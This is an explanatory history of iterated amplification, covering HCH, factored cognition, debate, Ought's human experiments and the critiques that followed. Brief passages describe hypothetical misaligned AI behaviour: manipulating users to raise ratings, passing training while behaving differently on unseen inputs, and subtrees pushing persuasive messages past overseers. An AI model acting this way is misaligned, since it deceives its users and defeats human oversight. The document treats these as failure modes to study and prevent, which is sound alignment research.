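# Why iterated amplification was scaled back and what it left behind

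## What iterated amplification promised, 2015 to 2018

Iterated amplification, also known as iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a scheme for training AI systems to do work too complicated for any person to do or check alone. Paul Christiano, who was at OpenAI when the main paper appeared, began developing it around 2015 as a contribution to AI alignment, the field that works on building AI systems that try to do what people want. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. A new model is then trained to give the combined answer directly, it replaces the old one, and the process repeats. Around 2018, many people in the field considered this one of the best technical plans they had. By 2022 few still worked on it under that name, though a good deal of later research grew out of it.

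### Tasks that nobody can judge

Every machine-learning method needs a training signal, a measure of how well the model did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a program can calculate the score. In labelling photographs or driving, a person can demonstrate the task or judge an attempt. But nobody can look at a design for a city's transit system, or a plan for defending a large computer network, and say with any confidence whether it is good. The results may show whether it was good years later, which is too slow for training.

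Developers in that position usually train on a stand-in that they can measure. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of using user-reported satisfaction to represent long-term benefit to society. A model trained heavily to raise those ratings may learn to manipulate users or keep up false appearances, because doing so can raise ratings faster than doing good. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. More capable models make the problem worse because they are better at finding ways to raise the measure without serving the aim.

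Christiano thought that declining to train models on such tasks would fail because of what he called competitiveness. If the safe method yields weaker or more expensive models than the ordinary one, somebody will use the ordinary one. So he wanted an overseer (the person, or person with AI helpers, whose judgments supply the training signal) whose abilities could grow along with the model's. His Arbital essay *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes an early form of the idea. An agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter agent, that second agent can oversee a third, and so on. In the essay, a man named Hugh rates the actions of an AI named Arthur, and may consult Arthur while deciding on the rating.

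### One round of the loop

The 2018 paper turned this into a concrete procedure. Call the overseer H and the model in training X. Four processes run side by side:

1. H receives a question and poses a subquestion that would help. A copy of X answers it. H poses another, and after a fixed number of these writes an answer to the original question. The system stores the whole transcript.
2. A second model, H′, trains on the transcripts until it can predict which subquestions H would pose and what H would conclude from the replies.
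3. H′ stands in for H and, with copies of X, answers a great many more questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of question and answer, so that it learns to go from one to the other with no subquestions in between.

In amplification, H or H′ works with copies of X. The last step, distillation, compresses what this slow system can do into one fast model. H′ stands in for H to save human time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take much less data than learning the whole task.

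At the start X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones, and X learns to copy those answers too. At each stage H and X together do modestly better than X alone, and X is trained to match them. If amplification adds an amount *a* to the model's ability and distillation loses an amount *d* of what H and X could do together, X keeps improving as long as *a* is larger than *d*.

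Iterated amplification closely resembles expert iteration, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero, except that it uses no external reward function. The objective is implicit in how the human, H, divides questions and weighs the answers. In the transit example, someone has to decide how to compare the benefits of two designs and which risks are acceptable, and the model being trained, X, is supposed to learn those value judgments along with the skill.

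### The alignment induction

So far this is a way of making models more capable. The argument that they would also stay aligned works like mathematical induction. It begins with a person, whose judgment is assumed to be aligned. If the model at some round is aligned, then a person assisted by several copies of it should be aligned too, and a little smarter than one copy. That team oversees the training of the next model. Because the team is smarter than the model it oversees, its judgment is safe to train on, and the next model comes out aligned. The process then repeats with the new model.

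Christiano, in *Iterated Amplification*, a sequence of posts that began to appear in November 2018, listed in the preface the hopes on which this depends:

- If the overseer is smarter than the agent in training, its judgment can safely serve as the objective.
- Training can work with very sparse feedback, so it does not matter much that such an overseer is slow and expensive.
- A team of aligned agents can be smarter than any single member and still be aligned.

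Christiano used "aligned" in a modest sense, to mean that a model is trying to do what its overseer wants, which leaves room for honest mistakes. Even so, the argument depends heavily on the hopes. The first, about distillation, could fail if a model gives approved answers throughout training but behaves differently on some input that no overseer ever saw. The third, about amplification, could fail if small faults in each copy add up to a large fault in the team. Because the argument is an induction, whatever goes wrong in one round becomes part of the overseer in the next. Christiano acknowledged these risks. The sequence contains whole posts on catastrophic errors, on worst-case performance, and on making an amplified system more reliable and harder to attack than its parts, and the preface describes the research program as preliminary.

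### HCH and factored cognition

In January 2016, Christiano proposed that if every step worked perfectly, the loop would converge to HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive acronym suggested by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that same person would if they had such a machine. The person can consult a copy of themselves, who can consult a further copy, without end. In a finite version, HCH₀ is the person alone, and HCHₙ₊₁ is the person with access to HCHₙ. If distillation lost nothing, each round of training would move the model up one level, from HCHₙ to HCHₙ₊₁. HCH is therefore an upper limit on what the method can achieve. Since even perfect training would reproduce HCH's errors, examining HCH is also a way to check whether the method's target is worth reaching. In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano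 called it the best precisely specified model so far of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he admitted that it had problems.

Whether HCH would work well depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people can divide hard thinking into small tasks, each of which someone can solve without knowledge of the whole. Each copy of the person in HCH comes to its question fresh and has limited time to answer it. If a problem can be solved only by someone who has worked on it for months, it is not obvious that any arrangement of fresh copies could solve it. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the method, divided the requirement into two parts. A person given a piece of the task has to be able to identify its smaller components, for instance by dividing "defend these servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on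 the routers, and the ways the two might interact. The person also has to be able to do the smallest pieces directly, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

Christiano and colleagues argued that dividing a task among copies of a model does not have to be efficient, as long as it helps *at all*. If ten copies working together do 10 percent better than one, the team still provides a useful training signal. The copies can work one after another on problems that are hard to do in parallel. Human organizations often outperform individuals despite office politics, which the copies don't have.

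This argument is reasonable for one round but weaker for fifty. The method keeps improving only while splitting the question keeps helping, at every level and for the questions that matter most. If the gain runs out early, the method stalls. The strong form of factored cognition is the claim that splitting will keep helping.

### Applying a permutation sixteen times

One of the paper's toy problems shows how a little human work on each question can add up to a great deal. A permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 64 sends each number to one of the 64, with no two going to the same place. The problem is to find where a number x ends up after σ is applied 16 times, written σ¹⁶(x).

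When asked for σ¹⁶(5), the overseer, H, does not know how to compute σ¹⁶ but knows that applying σ sixteen times is the same as applying σ⁸ twice. So H asks a copy of X for σ⁸(5). If the reply is 41, H then asks for σ⁸(41). If that reply is 12, H gives 12 as the answer to the original question. The two calls to the model produce a single training pair for X, "σ¹⁶(5), 12".

X could answer the σ⁸ questions because it had already learned to answer them from pairs of σ⁴ questions, which it had learned to answer from pairs of σ² questions. Each σ² question takes two look-ups of σ, and H gets the true answers to those from the data. The full tree beneath σ¹⁶(5) has 2 questions about σ⁸, 4 about σ⁴, 8 about σ² and 16 look-ups.

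| Question | Look-ups in the full tree | Calls to X for one training example |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(x) | 2 | 0 |
| σ⁴(x) | 4 | 2 |
| σ⁸(x) | 8 | 2 |
| σ¹⁶(x) | 16 | 2 |
| σ³²(x) | 32 | 2 |

Each further level doubles the middle column and leaves the right-hand one alone. After forty doublings the tree would contain more than a trillion look-ups, and a training example would still need two calls. Nobody ever builds the tree. Each round of training adds one level to it and then throws the structure away, so the finished model answers directly and may have found some quite different way of doing so. (Odd powers need one extra look-up, since σ²ᵏ⁺¹ is σᵏ twice and then σ once more.)

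Errors also pass up the tree. If X gets σ⁸ questions right 99 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, two replies will both be right about 98 percent of the time, and distillation then loses a little more accuracy. The same pattern appears in the paper's training curves, where the team's accuracy at one depth is slightly below X's accuracy one level down, and X is always less accurate than the team it imitates. On problems this small, the gaps closed as training went on.

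### What the 2018 experiment tested

Christiano and colleagues ran the loop on five problems of this type. In each, the model received a large block of data and answered questions about it, and H knew a rule for splitting the questions.

| Task | Question | How H split it | Times H was consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does σᵏ send x? | Apply half the power twice | 7,000 |
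| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition, then evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to this vertex's tree? | Find a vertex on the way to the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first vertex on the path and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What does f sum to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Put 0, then 1, in the first blank and add the results | 10,000 |

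The shortest-path rule improves on X's guesses as well as cutting the problem in half. To find the first step of a route, H asks X for a candidate, draws a second candidate either from X again or at random from the neighbouring vertices, and keeps whichever X reports to be closer to the destination. Early in training, X's suggestions are no better than chance, but the comparison makes the choice H makes with X's help slightly better than X's own. X learns to make that better choice, and its suggestions gradually become good.

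X was a Transformer, the type of neural network that underlies today's language models, and H′ was a smaller network of the same type. Neither H nor H′ saw the whole block of data. They worked only from the questions and replies, as factored cognition requires. Problem sizes grew from 8 to 64 as the model improved. For comparison, the researchers trained the same sort of model directly on the correct answers.

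Amplification solved all five tasks, at worst modestly slower than ordinary training. It took about twice the computation per question because the system had to produce its own training answers, but it needed much less supervision. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used only the few thousand to few tens of thousands of decompositions in the table. The main result is that the loop stayed stable on these tasks, even though a model learning from a team of its own copies might easily have drifted or gone in circles.

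The experiments didn't test the harder half of the proposal. H was a hand-written algorithm instead of a person, and the researchers wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The tasks were symbolic puzzles with known solutions, chosen so that the researchers could check the answers. The training questions already covered every subquestion that H would ask, which a designer would have to arrange carefully in a realistic setting. The experiments also didn't test the alignment induction, because the question of misalignment doesn't arise for a model that finds paths in graphs. OpenAI said in its announcement that using an actual person "introduces complications" and that it planned to do so later.

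### Debate and recursive reward modeling

Two other proposals from 2018 addressed the same problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, in which two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and each copy is trained to win. The scheme depends on the claim that lying in such a contest is harder than refuting a lie. If that is so, honest answers win even on questions the judge could not have settled alone, because an opponent can always steer the argument to a point small enough for the judge to check.

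Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they showed that the two are closely related. In complexity theory, the class PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. One definition of PSPACE uses games of polynomial length between two opponents, which corresponds to debate, and another uses recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification. In practice, the methods differ in who finds the important subquestion. Amplification relies on a person, or a model that imitates one, while debate relies on an opponent trained to find the weakest point. If the question is which holiday destination on a long list is best, a debate can end in two moves, because the opponent only has to name a better place, while an amplification tree has to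 work through the list by repeated halving. However, debate also trains models to be persuasive, a concern that Irving and colleagues discussed in a separate section.

DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling as a way to create agents that behave as their users intend. A network called a reward model learns from a user's feedback to predict what the user would approve of, and then supplies the reward for training an agent. When the user cannot evaluate the agent's work unaided, assistants trained earlier in the same way help. Christiano regarded the method, which DeepMind had reached mostly independently, as an instance of the general amplification framework. One important difference is that the overseers can judge results after the fact, so the agent can choose actions in ways that no person could follow. This makes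 a capable agent easier to build, but a group of weaker systems must then keep a stronger one in check.

### Who was working on it, and what would have counted as success

The work was centered at OpenAI, where Christiano, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving were writing on amplification and debate. The nonprofit Ought was researching factored cognition, and its co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller wrote the post on the factored cognition hypothesis for Christiano's sequence. The people and organizations involved had close ties. When the podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed Christiano, he was on Ought's board and was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.

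Iterated amplification also drew wider discussion, which was often critical. In March 2018, Christiano (2018), in *Prize for probable problems*, invited criticism by offering $10,000 for the best evidence that the approach was doomed, reasoning that many people favored it or something like it and ought to hear about any dealbreaker early. Yudkowsky posted a long set of challenges in May, and Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disputed the alignment induction in September. The forum LessWrong's index of posts tagged *Iterated Amplification* lists twenty-one from that year, by eleven different accounts. *Alignment Newsletter #31* (Shah, 2018) reported that iterated amplification was one of three subjects featured when the Alignment Forum, a site for researchers in the field, launched at the end of October. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*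 (Hubinger, 2020) still named it among the major contenders.

For Christiano, full success meant that developers would use the method every time they trained a system with deep learning, and that the resulting aligned models would match the best models built by any means. He also described a lesser success, in which the aligned models fell short of the frontier but could still help people with important work, including further safety research. The 2018 paper set the more immediate goal of applying the method to a messy real-world task, with people splitting it into parts, where no other way of training a model would work. Researchers first needed to find out whether people could split hard questions usefully, which they could test without training a model.

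## Ought's experiments with people, 2018 to 2020

In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written algorithm split the questions. Ought wanted to know whether people could split questions written in ordinary language. By July of that year, it had built its first software for testing factored cognition (Ought, 2018). For the next year and a half, its main experiments used only human participants and no machine-learning models.

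There were good reasons to run the experiments with people instead of models. The language models of the time could not usefully split an open-ended question, so a trial that relied on them would mostly have measured that weakness. HCH, the ideal that iterated amplification tries to approximate, is also a tree of people. If a tree of real people can't answer a question, a model that learns to imitate the tree probably can't either. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) gave the goal as learning whether iterated amplification, debate and related approaches are viable. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) called on psychologists, economists and other social scientists to help design experiments on the human side of alignment, and credited Ought's project as earlier work of this kind.

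People are imperfect stand-ins for copies of a model, though. They cost money, need time to learn a task, and remember what they saw in the previous one. Experiments with people are limited to trees with a handful of steps, while the theory involves trees with billions. Much of the later disagreement over Ought's results is about how much this difference matters.

### Mosaic

Ought's main tool was Mosaic, a web app that Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built in 2018. A user who received a question could answer it or pose subquestions. Each subquestion got its own workspace, where someone could answer it or split it further. The app also supported pointers, which let a user pass on a reference to a piece of text without copying it.

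The first version left people to find their own work in the tree. By the end of the year, Ought (2018) had added scheduling, so Mosaic could assign workspaces and many people could contribute to one tree, each seeing only a single node. The early trials were small, and Stuhlmüller acknowledged that the participants already knew the research background, including what amplification was and which problem it was meant to solve. Ought planned to move to contractors and longer experiments. By October 2019 it had more than 60 participants, who together worked over 150 hours a week.

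### Programming in relay

From September to November 2018, Ought also ran a simpler experiment outside Mosaic. Ben Goldhaber led it and wrote the software, with input from Owain Evans. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper. Players took ten-minute turns on a programming problem. The first player got only the problem, and later players also got a shared document of notes and any code written so far. A chain of turns ended when someone computed the right answer.

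The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code, with answers checked automatically. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A natural approach is to count the sums that use only 1s, then those that use 1s and 2s, and so on, reusing each count to get the next. A player who noticed this could explain it in a few lines, and the next player could turn it into code without working out the mathematics. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so ten minutes was sometimes barely enough to read the problem and the notes.

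In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work, and solved four.

On Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and reached the right answer. Seven people made good progress on Empty Chairs but didn't finish it. On A Scoop of Blancmange, the chain's answer was wrong by one part in a hundred million, which still counted as unsolved. The longest chain, 41 players, worked on Pandigital Step Numbers, which was to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. The code tracked which digits had appeared in a number, but one line failed to mark the first digit as present. It would therefore treat a number such as 9876543210, where the 9 occurs only at the start, as lacking a 9. The bug was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the problem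 and the program, which nobody could do in ten minutes.

The players' notes also caused problems. Some players used square brackets and strikethroughs to show others what to skip, but on several problems the document became so messy that later players spent their turns tidying it. One participant remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the full ten minutes reading it. The same participant did best when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. Factored cognition requires breaking a problem into jobs like that at every level, and on these problems the players often failed to do so.

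Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is *probably* less efficient than ordinary work on Project Euler problems. They did not conclude that it is much less efficient, because they had made no rigorous comparison and players might have improved with practice. The time spent per problem supports their caution. Forty-eight hours is 288 ten-minute turns, so the average problem received about seven turns, or 72 minutes of work, which is within the range one person would have needed. Fifteen of the 40 chains had five players or fewer and so received less than an hour. Many of the 36 failures are therefore chains that stopped early, and we can't tell from them whether a longer chain would have succeeded. The 41-player chain is better evidence of a real obstacle, because it received nearly seven hours of work.

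Relay was also only a loose test of factored cognition. Every player could see the original problem, and they worked in sequence on one shared document. In a tree like those Mosaic supports, each person would have received only a separate question. Goldhaber later said the experiment had not been very informative about the larger hypothesis, because it was unclear whether to blame the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

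### Judging one step of an argument

In Ought's earlier experiments, participants broke down a task in order to do it. During 2019, Ought switched to having them break down the evaluation of an expert's work (Ought, 2019). Evaluation is closer to what training requires, because an overseer who can reliably tell good answers from bad ones can supply a training signal without being able to produce the answers.

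Ought published the main result in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans and three colleagues. The experiment used 51 film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. For each one, an expert (an Ought employee who had read the whole review) wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, as a tree with the claim at the root, subclaims supporting it, and short quotations from the review supporting the subclaims. Another expert added quotations that undermined each part. The experiment tested whether people who had never read the review would notice when the claim was false.

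Each judge saw one step. Some judges saw the root claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was given those quotations. Each judge gave a percentage and a written explanation, but only the percentages counted towards the verdict. In debate, by comparison, the judge usually sees the entire exchange.

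Ought made three versions of each tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. Depth-2 trees added subclaims between the claim and the quotations, and averaged about four steps. The analysis used the 49 trees that had at least four judgments on every step, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. It included 2,722 judgments in total.

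To turn these numbers into a verdict, Ought first took a chosen percentile of the judgments on each step. If four judges answer 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 percent. A step passed if this figure was above a chosen threshold, and the whole argument tree passed only if every step did. Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, because accepting a false claim is more dangerous for an overseer than rejecting a true one. Recall is the share of true claims that are accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

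| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

(The counts at depths 0 and 1 include all 51 trees.)

Judges who saw only the claim gave a median answer of 50 percent for both true and false claims. Judges who saw evidence did better, but rejecting every claim would have been 51 percent accurate, so the 69 percent accuracy at depth 2 is a modest gain. The difference between depths is smaller still, with 33 of 51 verdicts correct at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2. Ought wrote that its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly. The comparison is also slightly unfair to depth 1, because some depth-2 judges saw more text.

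These are also the best figures that Ought could find. The researchers chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to get the highest recall with precision above 80 percent. At depth 2 the winning combination was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23 percent. With seven or eight judgments per step, the 1st percentile is close to the lowest answer anyone gave, so in effect one very sceptical judge could sink the whole argument. Other settings did worse:

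| Percentile | Threshold | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 69% | 91% | 42% |
| 1st | 29% | 67% | 90% | 38% |
| 25th | 50% | 59% | 60% | 50% |
| 50th | 75% | 55% | 60% | 25% |

The last row, which uses the median judge, is barely better than rejecting everything. Ought called the method brittle. The results depend so much on the settings because the judges disagreed widely about the same step and were too ready to believe claims. On most steps their average answer was above 50 percent, even where the expert knew the claim was false.

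### An argument that fooled the judges

One tree concerned a film that China had banned. The root claim was that the reviewer was glad to see the film's *political statement* reach a worldwide audience despite the ban. Four subclaims supported it, slightly simplified here:

- The reviewer emphasizes what the film says politically about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism.
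- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

A judge had to assume that all four subclaims were true and decide whether the root claim followed. It did not, because none of the subclaims gave the reason for the reviewer's excitement, which in the review was the film's artistic treatment of history. The gap is easy to miss because the reviewer talks about the politics and is excited that the film is spreading, which suggests excitement that the politics are spreading. The judges overlooked it, and the opposing expert could not point it out, because a rebuttal had to be a quotation from the review and nothing Ebert wrote there addressed the other expert's argument.

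The screen showed everything a judge needed to catch this. A more careful judge might have caught it, as might an opponent allowed to write a sentence of explanation. Ought proposed both remedies but had not tried them.

A different tree shows a harder problem. Its claim was that the film featured a group of high-school activists, and the quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as being about "slumming brats". From these alone, high-school students is a reasonable guess. Ebert meant immature adults, as a reader of the full review would know, since it mentions that one of them is a college graduate and contains other hints of the same kind. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, the pattern is

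P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The quoted evidence seems to support the claim, but the full review shows that it doesn't. A rebuttal had room for about 200 characters, while the relevant context was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000. A judge who saw only the quotations could not have detected the problem, however careful they were. Factored cognition has to rule out or work around cases like this, where a piece looks self-contained but depends on context the judge can't see.

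The same limits affected true claims. A review may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film seem innovative without using the word, and a few short quotations can't convey that impression. Using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent, Ought counted 12 true claims that failed and 9 false ones that passed. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to 8 of the 12 failures, so better quality control would have helped. Overlooked gaps in the evidence and overly complicated steps each contributed to 8 of the 9 cases where false claims passed.

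### The arithmetic of the weakest link

The rule that every step must pass rejects more sound arguments as arguments get longer. Suppose judges correctly pass a sound step 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes on different steps are independent. A sound argument with four steps would then pass only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴).

Ought's judges did worse than that. At the best setting, 10 of 24 true claims passed, at an average of 4.2 steps each. On the same assumption of independence, this corresponds to passing a sound step about 81 percent of the time. (Some of the steps in those trees were not really sound, because the experts had made mistakes, so this may be unfair to the judges.)

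Ought hoped to eventually use trees of depth 5, which it thought should reliably settle a much larger set of claims, including claims about whole collections of books. The depth-2 trees had about 3.2 subclaims each. If claims at each further level split into that many subclaims, a depth-3 tree would have about 14 steps and a depth-5 tree about 150.

| Steps in a sound argument | Passes if judges are right 90% of the time | 95% | 99% |
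|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (depth 2) | 66% | 81% | 96% |
| 14 (depth 3) | 23% | 49% | 87% |
| 150 (depth 5) | less than 0.01% | 0.05% | 22% |

A sound depth-5 argument would pass nine times out of ten only if judges wrongly rejected no more than about one sound step in 1,400. Using more judges per step would reduce random errors, but it wouldn't help with a step like the one about high-school activists, where all the judges lack the same context. Lowering the threshold would let through more true claims, but also more false ones. Debate avoids some of this problem because the judge only has to settle the point that the opponent contests. OpenAI was testing debate with human judges and physics questions around the same time.

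Ought listed the experiment's other weaknesses at length. The same expert wrote both the claim and the argument for it, and had been told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Some participants judged several steps of one tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded people who said they had learned too much. Ought planned to try longer texts and deeper trees. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in alignment discussions, later wrote under Evans's post that the reported experiments did not seem very conclusive. He asked whether there had been any more, and could find nothing newer. By then Ought had turned to other work, after deciding that results of this kind were hard to interpret.

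### Wentworth's case from human organizations

In August 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that the experiments had only confirmed what anyone with a job should have known. He said his post was a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions, harsher than his considered view. The post became a standard criticism of the whole approach.

Wentworth described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that real bureaucracies work badly even though most of the people in them are decent and trying to help, because coordinating people and defining who does what are hard in themselves. He therefore rejected the defense that HCH would avoid the failures of real bureaucracies because it would have no office politics. For example, he would expect a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law to produce a worse contract together than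 a business owner who was also an expert on contracts. Companies have had strong incentives for centuries to solve this kind of problem, and in his view they have found no general solution.

He didn't deny that some problems factor well, as assembly lines show. But an alignment plan built on factoring needs nearly every subproblem to factor, because one important subproblem that doesn't could ruin the result. Another commenter on the post, who had worked on engineering teams, gave examples of problems that don't factor well. A problem with a laser is sometimes best solved by changing an algorithm, and a problem with a chip by noticing that the customer's requirements are not what everyone thought. This commenter thought that ten engineers who constantly explain things to each other can find such solutions, but that a hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each would fail because nobody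 would understand enough of the project.

Wentworth's evidence from Ought was one participant's account of the relay game. In that account, the shared notes were mostly useless, and eventually somebody, usually the same person, ignored them and solved the whole problem in a single turn. The project's records support the complaint about the notes, but they also include the chains on Prize Strings, where players did build on each other's work. Wentworth's post left out the film reviews, which came closer to the conditions of HCH.

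He also recalled that when Christiano told him about Ought's upcoming experiments in the summer of 2019, he asked what the fallback would be when they failed. Christiano said it was to return to more foundational research. Relay had ended the previous November, so the upcoming experiments were presumably the ones on evaluation. By 2022 Christiano had moved to more foundational work, but he had other reasons as well, and the anecdote does not establish that Ought's results changed his mind.

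### Copies that want the same thing

Wei Dai replied that Wentworth was relying on intuitions about organizations, which differ from HCH in two important ways. Real people have different interests, even when most of them consciously try to help. They are also expensive, so organizations have to economize on them, whereas HCH can have any number of coordinators. Dai pointed to the economic theory of the firm, which explains why companies exist and where markets go wrong. In its models, participants want different things, and most of the inefficiencies would disappear without that assumption.

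Wentworth had studied the same theory and drawn a different lesson. He thought the main difficulty was working out who or what had contributed to a result, which was a problem of missing information as much as conflicting interests. A member of the team that runs LessWrong supported him with a story from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The writer's housemates trusted each other completely, yet they spent hours every week negotiating which activities were safe enough. They finally agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house one dollar per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. Nobody had been cheating before, but the price let each person see how much an activity burdened the others. Wentworth added that startups of about twenty people had also had plenty of coordination problems, even though everyone more or less wanted the company to succeed.

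These examples show that coordination takes effort even among people with shared aims. But as Dai replied, labor is nearly free in HCH, so the examples don't show that this effort would make it fail. He objected that Wentworth was more confident than his evidence allowed, though he described himself as fairly skeptical of HCH.

Another of Wentworth's arguments depends less on the analogy with companies. Suppose that somewhere deep in the tree, one copy ignores its question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know X. If the argument is persuasive enough, the copy above passes it on, and so does the next. In a tree of astronomical size this will happen many times, and the messages most likely to be passed on will crowd out the others. The message that reaches the top may then be the result of a huge unintended search for persuasive text, even if every copy means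 well. The film-review experiment didn't test this, because a tree with four steps is too small for such a competition. Also, only the judges' numbers counted, so nothing they wrote in their explanations could travel up the tree. Passing on only numbers could be a partial defence, but it would make the copies much less useful to each other.

### What a small tree could have shown

Rohin Shah, who writes the *Alignment Newsletter*, disagreed with Wentworth for a different reason. He had predicted relay's difficulties before anyone played and still thought iterated amplification could work, so the failure gave him little reason to change his mind. He had estimated that one hard Project Euler problem would take more than 250 hours of work, or 1,500 people at ten minutes each, and thought the chain might never finish unless it included an expert who could solve the problem in a single turn.

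Shah's hopes rested on two features that a trial with volunteers could not include. If the same model fills every position in the tree, developers have to work out a good procedure for dividing the work only once, while a human organization has to teach it to each new employee. The tree could also be far larger than any company. If each question leads to two subquestions, a hundred rounds of training approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ copies, which could use methods close to brute force that no company would consider. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, though he said that if so much depended on it, testing it with people should be a high priority. He did not accept the point about scale, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow and he saw no reason to expect the trend to reverse at some enormous size.

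Shah had said in an earlier discussion that he did not expect a small group of people to solve the hard exercises in a textbook by factoring them, at least without additional tricks, and that he doubted Ought had expected it either. From early on, Ought had talked about larger trees in which software would reuse successful decompositions or carry them out automatically. Shah thought Ought tended to pick tasks on which success would support a case for safety, rather than tasks on which failure would refute factored cognition.

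This defence is fair for the relay results but works less well for the film reviews. The prediction there was only that an argument would be easier to judge in smaller steps than in one. The judges did not have to do anything close to brute force or solve a problem beyond one person's reach. Christiano and colleagues had said that splitting a task need only help *a little* for the loop to get started, and a depth-2 tree should be able to show that much. We can't tell from Ought's data whether it did, because accuracy was 69 percent against 65 on about fifty trees, and the settings were fitted afterwards. Ought could have answered the question with the same software and the same sort of participants by using a larger sample and fixing the settings in advance.

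The two sides disagreed less about small groups than the tone of the exchange suggests. Shah thought that several copies of himself would do far better than one if they had time to work out how to cooperate. Wentworth imagined the same situation and agreed that a small team of Wentworths would do much better than he could alone, though he expected them to succeed mainly by using only a few of the copies.

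## Ought's turn from experiments to Elicit

Ought stopped its experiments on evaluating arguments at the end of 2019 and began building software. The result was Elicit, which started as a tool for forecasters, became an assistant for reading scientific papers, and split off as a company in September 2023. Ought still thought that splitting hard questions into small tasks was a promising way to make AI safe. But language models would now do those tasks, and Ought would choose which questions to split based on what Elicit's users needed.

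### From forecasts to literature reviews

Ought (2020) introduced Elicit that October to automate the reasoning in judgmental forecasting, where people estimate the chance of an event by weighing evidence instead of running a statistical model. Forecasters could use it to build probability distributions, track their beliefs over time and work together. Ought also wrote Ergo, a programming library that combined people's forecasts with models. Ought later gave up this line of work, explaining that for many questions the main obstacle to a good forecast was a lack of careful research, which better forecasting software could not supply.

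During 2021 Ought turned Elicit into an assistant for literature reviews. It used language models for separate tasks, such as finding, summarizing and classifying papers, and connected them into one workflow. By April 2022, Ought had eight people and worked only on Elicit (Ought, 2022). Its money came from Open Philanthropy and other donors who wanted the development of AI to go well. Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users at the start of 2022, about 10,000 by August, and more than 200,000 by September 2023.

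In August 2022, during a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, somebody asked Ought's staff why building a product was better than "working straight on alignment". They replied that their experiments with people had been pure alignment research, and that choosing a task had felt about as hard as choosing a way to split it up. They could have used essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether splitting the task had failed or would have worked on a simpler one. Their findings seemed brittle and unlikely to carry over to real use. They said a product would give them real tasks, and so a better idea of which research would matter.

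Ought also turned to Elicit because alignment research has to move from theory to practice at some point, and because the team liked building things. They hoped Elicit would give other developers a safer design to copy out of self-interest, which would help with the problem Christiano called competitiveness.

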